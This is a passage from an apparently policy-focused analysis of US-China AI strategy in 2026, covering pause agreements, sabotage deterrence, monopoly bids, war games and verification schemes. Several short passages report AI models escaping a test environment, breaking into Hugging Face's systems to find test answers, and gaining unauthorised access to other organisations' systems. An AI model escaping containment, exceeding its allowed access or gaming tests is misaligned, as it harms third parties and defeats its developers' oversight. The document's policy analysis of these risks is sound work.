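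On 10 November Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to include exchanges on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control, as well as a direct channel for serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working yet. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks how the two sides will define an incident and who will staff each end of the channel. A stolen model, an intrusion by AI agents and a market crash would each require different officials.

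At the Shenzhen meeting, by Bessent's account, the two presidents also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not take major military action on its own. China said that the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had reached an understanding that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

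None of this limits what either country may build, so the talks have not tested whether a pause is possible. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve such discussions, but he considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. Kokotajlo expected the side falling behind to be keenest on a deal. Both men may be right, since the leading country can hold talks without giving up its lead.

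Inspections look even further off. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries at present. It says Washington has no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and Beijing cannot let outsiders access confidential model weights and training processes. The second objection is weaker for the many Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. It remains strong for unreleased models and their training methods, which inspectors would most need to check under a pause. But Beijing has not yet refused a specific inspection scheme proposed to it in public.

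The talks have done more for crisis management. The researcher Christopher LaRoche considers a case in which AI agents accidentally break into sensitive Chinese or American systems. Neither government would currently have a clear way to assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. A working channel between them would help with such false alarms, whichever strategy they followed.

Their armed forces are also talking more. American and Chinese defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, says Washington wants "strategic stability" and is not seeking regime change, but still insists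 on a favourable balance of power in the region. A Chinese planner who feared a decisive American advantage would want to know whether there is a limit to the advantage Washington seeks.

Much of this progress depends on Trump and Xi personally. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A pause meant to last a decade or more would have to survive several changes of leader and at least one bad quarrel.

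### What companies do when they would have to stop alone

Two decisions in 2026 show how far a company will restrain itself while its competitors carry on.

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan told TIME that such commitments made little sense if competitors were advancing rapidly. Anthropic had advertised its caution more than any other company, so its retreat is strong evidence against any strategy that relies on one developer's promise to stop.

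OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had already paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Both pauses gave up valuable time in an industry where a new model may lead the rankings for only a few weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

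Eleven days is about a twentieth of the American lead over China, though. OpenAI's closest competitors are also American, and it could expect to catch up with them quickly. It knew what had gone wrong, how to fix it, and how to tell when the fix was finished. Anthropic's old promise might have required it to wait for a scientific advance that could take years, while others trained the models it had agreed not to train. A company can evidently stop for a repair without falling far behind, but no leading company has tried stopping until somebody solves the control problem.

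Serious incidents seem to make short halts easier. In July some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a test. The Tribune's *TechTonic* also describes three cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. After such incidents, a company's engineers can point to a specific fault rather than only a forecast.

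Company leaders say they would accept a slower pace if everyone did. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call in September. Clark reproduces a statement whose signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and co-founders or chief scientists of Google and OpenAI.

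This is how players in a trust dilemma would behave. A leading company might also behave this way if it wanted regulators to preserve its position near the top, and it gives up nothing by signing a statement. The better test is whether companies accept binding rules. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia agreed to a safety commitment with the White House, but it was voluntary. So far, then, a government that wanted a pause could expect some help from its companies in designing one, but could not expect them to start one on their own.

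### Whether any state has threatened sabotage

As of early December 2026, no government has publicly threatened to sabotage a rival's AI project to prevent superintelligence, and there is no public evidence that one has done so. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in March is the closest physical parallel, but it was part of a war with the United States that had other causes. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, but no state had sent them. American restrictions on chip sales slow Chinese projects, but they are much milder than sabotage.

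In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MAIM was already largely in place. Since then, American companies have moved noticeably closer to its red line, and METR's findings on Anthropic appeared in the press, where any foreign government could read them. China's visible response was to continue with summits and a dialogue on safety. When Chen Yixin warned of the danger from American models, he proposed strengthening China's defences, which is closer to Mazarr's advice than to Hendrycks's.

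This silence has several possible explanations. China may not think that anyone is close to a decisive advantage, in which case deterrence has not yet been tested. It may have concluded that nobody would believe a threat against a nuclear power. Or it may be secretly sabotaging projects, which an outsider could not distinguish from ordinary technical faults.

Secret sabotage could slow a project, but it would not deter anyone who did not know about it. Neither the United States nor China has said publicly which projects it would attack, so the presumption that states would act is untested. The claim that deterrence is already the default has weaker support, because an unannounced threat gives a company or a president no reason to hold back.

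### What players do in simulations

Since real governments have not yet faced these choices, researchers have asked people to act them out.

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise in which teams represent governments and AI companies as AI grows more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games run over four years. Races tended to destabilise the game. Players often negotiated international agreements but then found them hard to keep, and weak computer security repeatedly changed who was ahead. Good outcomes generally required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

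These findings fit the criticisms of all three strategies. They suggest that rivals are willing to sign a pause but likely to strain it, and that a monopolist will have trouble keeping its secrets. But they are the facilitators' observations, not outcomes counted under controlled conditions. The designers also decided beforehand how AI would progress and how dangerous it would be. If the rules make racing hazardous, players who race will do badly whether or not the real technology works that way.

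RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises simulate a single crisis rather than a long race. In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, players act as senior American officials responding to a wave of cyberattacks, without knowing at first whether a foreign state, terrorists or an uncontrolled AI is behind it. Much of their response depended on whom they held responsible. This supports the worry about misread sabotage and makes the new incident channel look more useful than its modest wording suggests. The exercise provides little evidence about China's behavior because the players take the American side.

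The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop games while preparing *AI 2027*. Participants played governments, company leaders and the AIs themselves, and the project used the results to make its scenario more realistic. The games are not independent evidence for the scenario, because the same people who expected a dangerous race also set the starting conditions.

The war games differ most from the real world on sabotage. In the games that Abecassis saw, the American and Chinese teams usually sabotaged each other, but as far as anyone can tell, the real governments have not. Players risk nothing by escalating, and a game that lasts an afternoon rewards bold moves. But the games also start at, or soon reach, a point where superintelligence is close and all the players believe in it. If real leaders came to share that belief, they might behave more like the players.

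## Combining the strategies, and what follows when one fails

A government can combine the strategies or switch between them. Threats can keep states in a pause, and a standoff can end in a treaty. Most combinations fix a serious weakness in one strategy but introduce a new weakness.

### A pause with destruction built in

Under Plan A, companies keep building data centres while the deal holds back dangerous research, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume at a much faster pace. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo imagines two countries that agree to slow down in 2029, when they are a year from superintelligence. If the deal broke in 2033, they might be only a month away. Plan A therefore tries to make the build-up reversible by ensuring that, if the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since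 the deal began.

Kokotajlo suggests two ways to do this. New chips could be designed to stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. Because a government might suspect a hidden way round the code, the United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, for example, and China could build its in Canada. Each side could then seize the other's sites, though the staff would presumably wreck the chips first. This would be very expensive but nearly bloodless, whereas firing missiles at data centres in northern Virginia could start a world war. Kokotajlo expects some countries to volunteer as hosts in return for money, part ownership or the chance to see what the data centres are doing.

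The scheme provides a way to punish violations of a pause without going to war, and it gives deterrence a form of sabotage that should work when needed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questions whether it would work fast enough. A state that cheated might finish its project within days, or copy its model elsewhere just before losing the data centre. It might also have disabled the shut-off codes and flown in troops to defend the site. Enforcement would be harder still with a third power. If some of Europe's data centres were within American reach and the rest within Chinese reach, neither country could stop Europe alone.

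Forethought worries most about whether any state would carry out the punishment for cheating. Fear of retaliation, which stops states from attacking in nuclear deterrence, could here stop a state from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. The punishing state would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, or the cheat could soon rebuild. Plan A confines AI-driven industry to monitored zones, partly to keep growth even between countries. *Introducing Plan A* calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. By then, most of the physical economy might be in those zones.

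China would have less reason than the United States to carry out the threat to destroy the new chips. Forethought reports that in Plan A's scenario for 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. Each also keeps a reserve of chips in proportion to what it had before the deal, which gives the United States a ten-to-one advantage in reserves. Suppose that a race with all the new chips carries a 60% risk of catastrophe and a race with only the reserves carries a 27.75% risk, as in the worked example. Suppose also that each side's chance of winning matches its share of the two countries' chips. At C = 1, where C is the loss a government assigns to catastrophe, destroying the new chips is worth 0.73 to the United States and 0.24 to China, before subtracting the economic loss. At C = 0 it is still worth 0.40 to the United States, but China would do better to leave the chips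 alone even if destroying them caused no economic loss. These calculations ignore the cheating side's head start. They suggest that the threat would restrain China more than the United States, and that its effect on the United States would weaken if Chinese leaders became less afraid of catastrophe.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but also the last chance to recognise a false alarm.

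Its other suggestion is to freeze the number of chips first and let methods improve slowly, so that fewer chips would be available if the pause collapsed. A government could add chips later if this went badly, but would find it very hard to destroy chips it had already added. One drawback is that hidden projects can copy methods. Another is that adding chips may be a safer way to improve AI, because it allows large models that reason in readable words instead of smaller ones whose reasoning nobody can follow. A government should therefore freeze chips first if it fears collapse more than cheating, and restrict methods first if the reverse is true.

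### A standoff that leads to inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to admit inspectors, so that states no longer have to act on spies' reports alone. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes two ways a standoff might change when a secret project is exposed. In one, rivals accept token concessions from the leader because they underestimate the danger, and the leader uses the extra months to gain a decisive advantage. In the other, the rivals insist on concessions that level the field, and the leader joins a multinational project. The slow response in the first scenario has a precedent in the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which foreign inspectors first visited two years after a defector reported it.

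Rivals should therefore judge an offer by how soon it takes effect and whether the leader can take it back. Handing over chips or admitting inspectors within a week would pass this test, but a promise of talks would not. A new weakness appears later, because states that trust inspectors have less reason to keep their saboteurs ready. If the inspectors leave, those states may have no means of stopping a rival.

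### A leader that reassures its rivals

A bid for monopoly gives rivals a reason to attack before it succeeds. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage.

Such a promise is hard to believe. A penalty that looks large today might be trivial to a country that advanced AI had made immensely rich. Leaders also change, and even the same leaders may want different things once nobody can resist them.

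A sacrifice made in advance is not enough to make a government's promise credible. An aggressive government has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, so it would make the same sacrifice and break its word later. The penalty must fall only on a government that breaks the promise, and it must exceed what even an aggressive government would gain from domination. Ordinary loss of reputation is probably too small a penalty, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

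| Measure | What the United States would do | Why rivals might still doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI models | Train models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Someone could retrain a model in secret |
| Control by Congress | Require consultation before a first strike and earlier notice of covert action | An attack that took hours could escape a law written for longer wars |
| Chips in escrow | Keep many AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them | The United States might take them back by force |
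| Active shields | Build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | The operator might deceive the weapon or build others without the limit |
| Automatic degradation | Set important American assets to lock or self-destruct after an American first strike | The United States might build replacements without the trigger |

Patell and Guest call the last three measures speculative and think the US government is very unlikely to accept them today. Placing chips in escrow closely resembles Plan A's data centres in Mongolia, so the same arrangement could support either a pause or a leader's promise.

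Rivals are easier to reassure if they are unsure whether they face a threat. Suppose a rival considers domination twice as bad as war, so that it attacks if it sees more than a 50% chance of being dominated. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and 90% sure that Washington would use it, restraint measures have to lower that 90% to below 50%. If it instead sees only a 75% chance that such an advantage is possible and an 85% chance that the United States would get it, lowering the 90% to 78% is enough. Modest measures could therefore prevent a war, provided that the United States adopts them before its rivals become sure of the danger.

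A public rule about AI-designed weapons could also backfire by suggesting that such weapons are coming. A deeper problem is that a monopolist has to stop others from catching up. Patell and Guest would rule out only threats to a country's survival, but Beijing might see American control of Chinese AI research as such a threat. Restraint therefore suits a leader that can accept eventually losing its monopoly.

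The leading country could also slow down at home first. Kokotajlo now wishes that Plan A had begun with American regulation, followed by a deal only if China raced ahead. He tentatively suggests making companies use 80% of their computing budgets to serve customers and 20% for research and training, down from perhaps half now. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50%. If the United States led by seven months and China did not slow at all, China would draw level after 28 months with a 25% slowdown, or 14 months with a 50% slowdown. Kokotajlo expects China to slow too, because it copies so much American work. Washington would therefore have a year or more to see whether Beijing responds, and could reverse the rule if it did not. None of this would require an inspection treaty.

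### Several states that can each stop the work

Multi-sovereign deterrence would combine an international consortium with MAIM. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier compute into a few secure facilities and develop AI there. Each member state would keep its own means of monitoring the work and halting it, from shared off-switches to outside intervention in extreme cases.

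Concentrating the chips makes a forbidden project easier to detect, and detection is MAIM's weakest point. A consortium adds the danger that whoever runs the world's only advanced AI project might come to rule the world, and the separate switches guard against this. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a similar scenario in which the nuclear powers move all frontier AI into one complex and inspect one another to prevent theft or secret work.

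But giving each member a switch also gives each a veto. If each of ten members had an independent 2% chance per year of halting the work without good reason, at least one would do so in about 18% of years. Requiring several members to agree would make such halts rarer, but then a majority could run the project for its own benefit. As with the Baruch Plan, neither leading state would want to give up its own projects first. Middle powers such as France and Britain could found the organisation, but until the United States and China joined, it would control little of what it was meant to control.

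### A pause after somebody has won

Some advocates of caution argue that if nobody agrees to pause in time, whoever wins the race should stop before building far more powerful AI. They doubt that hostile powers can keep a balance through every further advance in AI, and think a war or a treaty may eventually leave one country or coalition able to disarm everyone else. With the race over, the winner would have no reason to hurry.

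The argument is that keeping the peace and preventing anyone from building superintelligence is a fairly narrow task, which AI at about the level of the best humans might manage. Designing a much more intelligent successor that stays trustworthy is harder, and a mistake could be permanent. The winner could set a date for reconsidering the pause, perhaps a century ahead, so that it did not become permanent through neglect.

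*Introducing Plan A* includes a cooperative version in which governments, in about 2040, give the final say over nuclear weapons to AIs that they have good reason to trust, while people still decide ordinary policy. Alexander thinks the AIs should then have until 2100 if they need that long to be sure that superintelligence is safe.

Pausing after winning a monopoly removes the need for haste, but only after the most dangerous part, in which the winner risks war and loss of control. The winner's promise to stop is also no more reliable than the promises that Patell and Guest examine. The AIs enforcing a lasting pause would have to be too strong for any state to switch off, so nobody could correct the mistake if they proved untrustworthy. A government can sensibly prepare for such a pause, but the prospect of it is a poor reason to seek a monopoly.

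### What each failure leaves behind

If a pause collapses, the world will have more chips than when the pause began, unless the pause also kept their number from growing. Forethought calculates that under Plan A the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By these estimates, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

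A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take time however many chips a company has. An experiment that needs a week to produce a result, for example, will not finish sooner with more chips. This affects the figures a great deal. If such waiting made up a tenth of the original year, the explosion would take about seven weeks in 2033 and five in 2040. A government that needed months to respond would still be too late.

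If the deal collapsed, the first company or country to break out could also immediately use methods that companies had published but nobody had been allowed to use under the deal. More companies and countries would be able to try. China would be much closer to the American level than before, which Forethought considers a serious drawback because it fears a lasting Chinese dictatorship. SammyDMartin and colleagues warn that a partly effective pause may be worse than none if it slows the most careful developers most.

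A failed bid for monopoly usually leaves a hostile balance. The leader still has its chips and researchers, but its rivals have caught up and now know what it intended. SammyDMartin and colleagues think that states which start by cooperating can still switch to a bid for monopoly or to a moratorium, but that a state which starts with a bid will find it far harder to switch to cooperation or a moratorium, because the race undermines trust. The nuclear case supports this view. The American monopoly ended in 1949, but the first treaty limiting nuclear tests came fourteen years later, and the ABM Treaty twenty-three years later. A bid could also fail through loss of control of the AI, which would leave no chance to try another strategy. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives an attempt at domination by one country a one-in-four chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, compared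 with three in four for an attempt to share power. These are one writer's guesses, but few people who fear loss of control would consider the attempt at domination safer.

If the balance breaks because one side pulls ahead and nobody stops it, the result is a monopoly. If both sides constantly sabotage each other, they still race, but more slowly and from hidden or hardened data centres that inspectors would later struggle to find. If they fight, they may destroy enough chips to cause a pause that neither chose. The pause would last only until one of them rebuilt, because they would still know how to train the models.

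SammyDMartin and colleagues consider a switch from a moratorium to a bid for strategic advantage infeasible. That seems right for an orderly change of policy, but a state that breaks out of a pause is also making that switch, and will have been planning it while its rivals kept to the agreement.

### How difficulty and time affect the choice

The same analysis compares strategies by how hard it is to make AI do what its makers intend, and by how soon AI will be able to replace a person in any remote job. In its third strategy, cooperative development, several countries build AI under common rules and use it for defence. This is closer to Mazarr's resilient balance than to MAIM.

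| What controlling AI requires | Under 5 years left | 5 to 20 years left | Over 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods | Monopoly, or a pause if very little time is left | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| Methods that are now experimental | Monopoly or a pause | Cooperation under stricter rules, or monopoly | Cooperation |
| Entirely new methods, if control is possible at all | Pause | Pause | Cooperation |

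Monopoly does best where advanced AI is fairly easy to control and time is short, because a single project can act quickly and keep dangerous models from spreading. An attempt at monopoly that starts too early provokes a race without bringing the advantage any closer. If AI is very hard to control, it hardly matters who wins, so stopping development is the only sensible choice unless there are decades left to solve the problem.

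The table assumes that a government can carry out any of the three strategies, has no prior preference among them, and knows how hard control is. Uncertainty about that difficulty strengthens the case for a pause. Suppose a monopoly bid is worth 0.9 if control is easy and −C if it is hard, while a pause is worth 0.5 in both cases. If there is a 20% chance that control is hard, the pause has the higher expected value when C exceeds 1.1. If the chance is 10%, C has to exceed 3.1. A government can therefore prefer a pause even if it thinks control is probably easy, provided its rival will keep to the pause too.

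### What an adviser should estimate first

The first estimate should be the chance that a project racing at full speed would lose control of its AI, because winning is worth little if that chance is high.

1. Is the risk of losing control too high for a race to be worth winning? In the worked example, racing while the rival pauses beats a mutual pause only if the risk is below 0.4/(0.9 + C). That limit is 44% at C = 0, 21% at C = 1 and 14% at C = 2. Above it, a government should reject a monopoly even if its rival would stand aside, and should try for a pause.
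2. How long will it be before AI does most AI research? If several years remain, governments can negotiate limits and build the equipment to verify them. If only months remain, they need a crude freeze that inspectors can check at once, such as switching chips off.
3. Would the rival stop as well? Only a specific offer can test this. If the rival would stop in return for a share of the benefits, the leader should work out what share it can afford. If it refuses every reasonable offer, a pause is unavailable for now, and the choice is between a balance and a monopoly.
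4. Could each side detect a breach and respond before it became decisive? If so, the threat of sabotage or a renewed race can support a pause or a balance. If a state could see a breach but not stop it in time, it needs shut-off switches or exposed data centres in place beforehand. If it could not see one, it should harden its own defences and avoid threats that it might carry out by mistake.
5. If the risk of losing control is low and the rival refuses to stop, would a lead become decisive before the rival caught up or attacked? A lead of six to eight months gives little reason to think so. If the answer is yes, the leader should adopt restraint measures before its rivals become certain of the outcome. If it is no, it should aim for a balance.
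6. What would be left if these estimates were wrong? Where two choices look about equally good, the better one is the one that a government can more easily leave. That counts against a monopoly bid, and against a pause that lets chips accumulate with no means of removing them.

A government can start registering chips and developing monitoring devices before it has answers. Both would help inspectors under a pause and reduce false alarms in a standoff. 80,000 Hours estimates that Plan A's initial verification hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.
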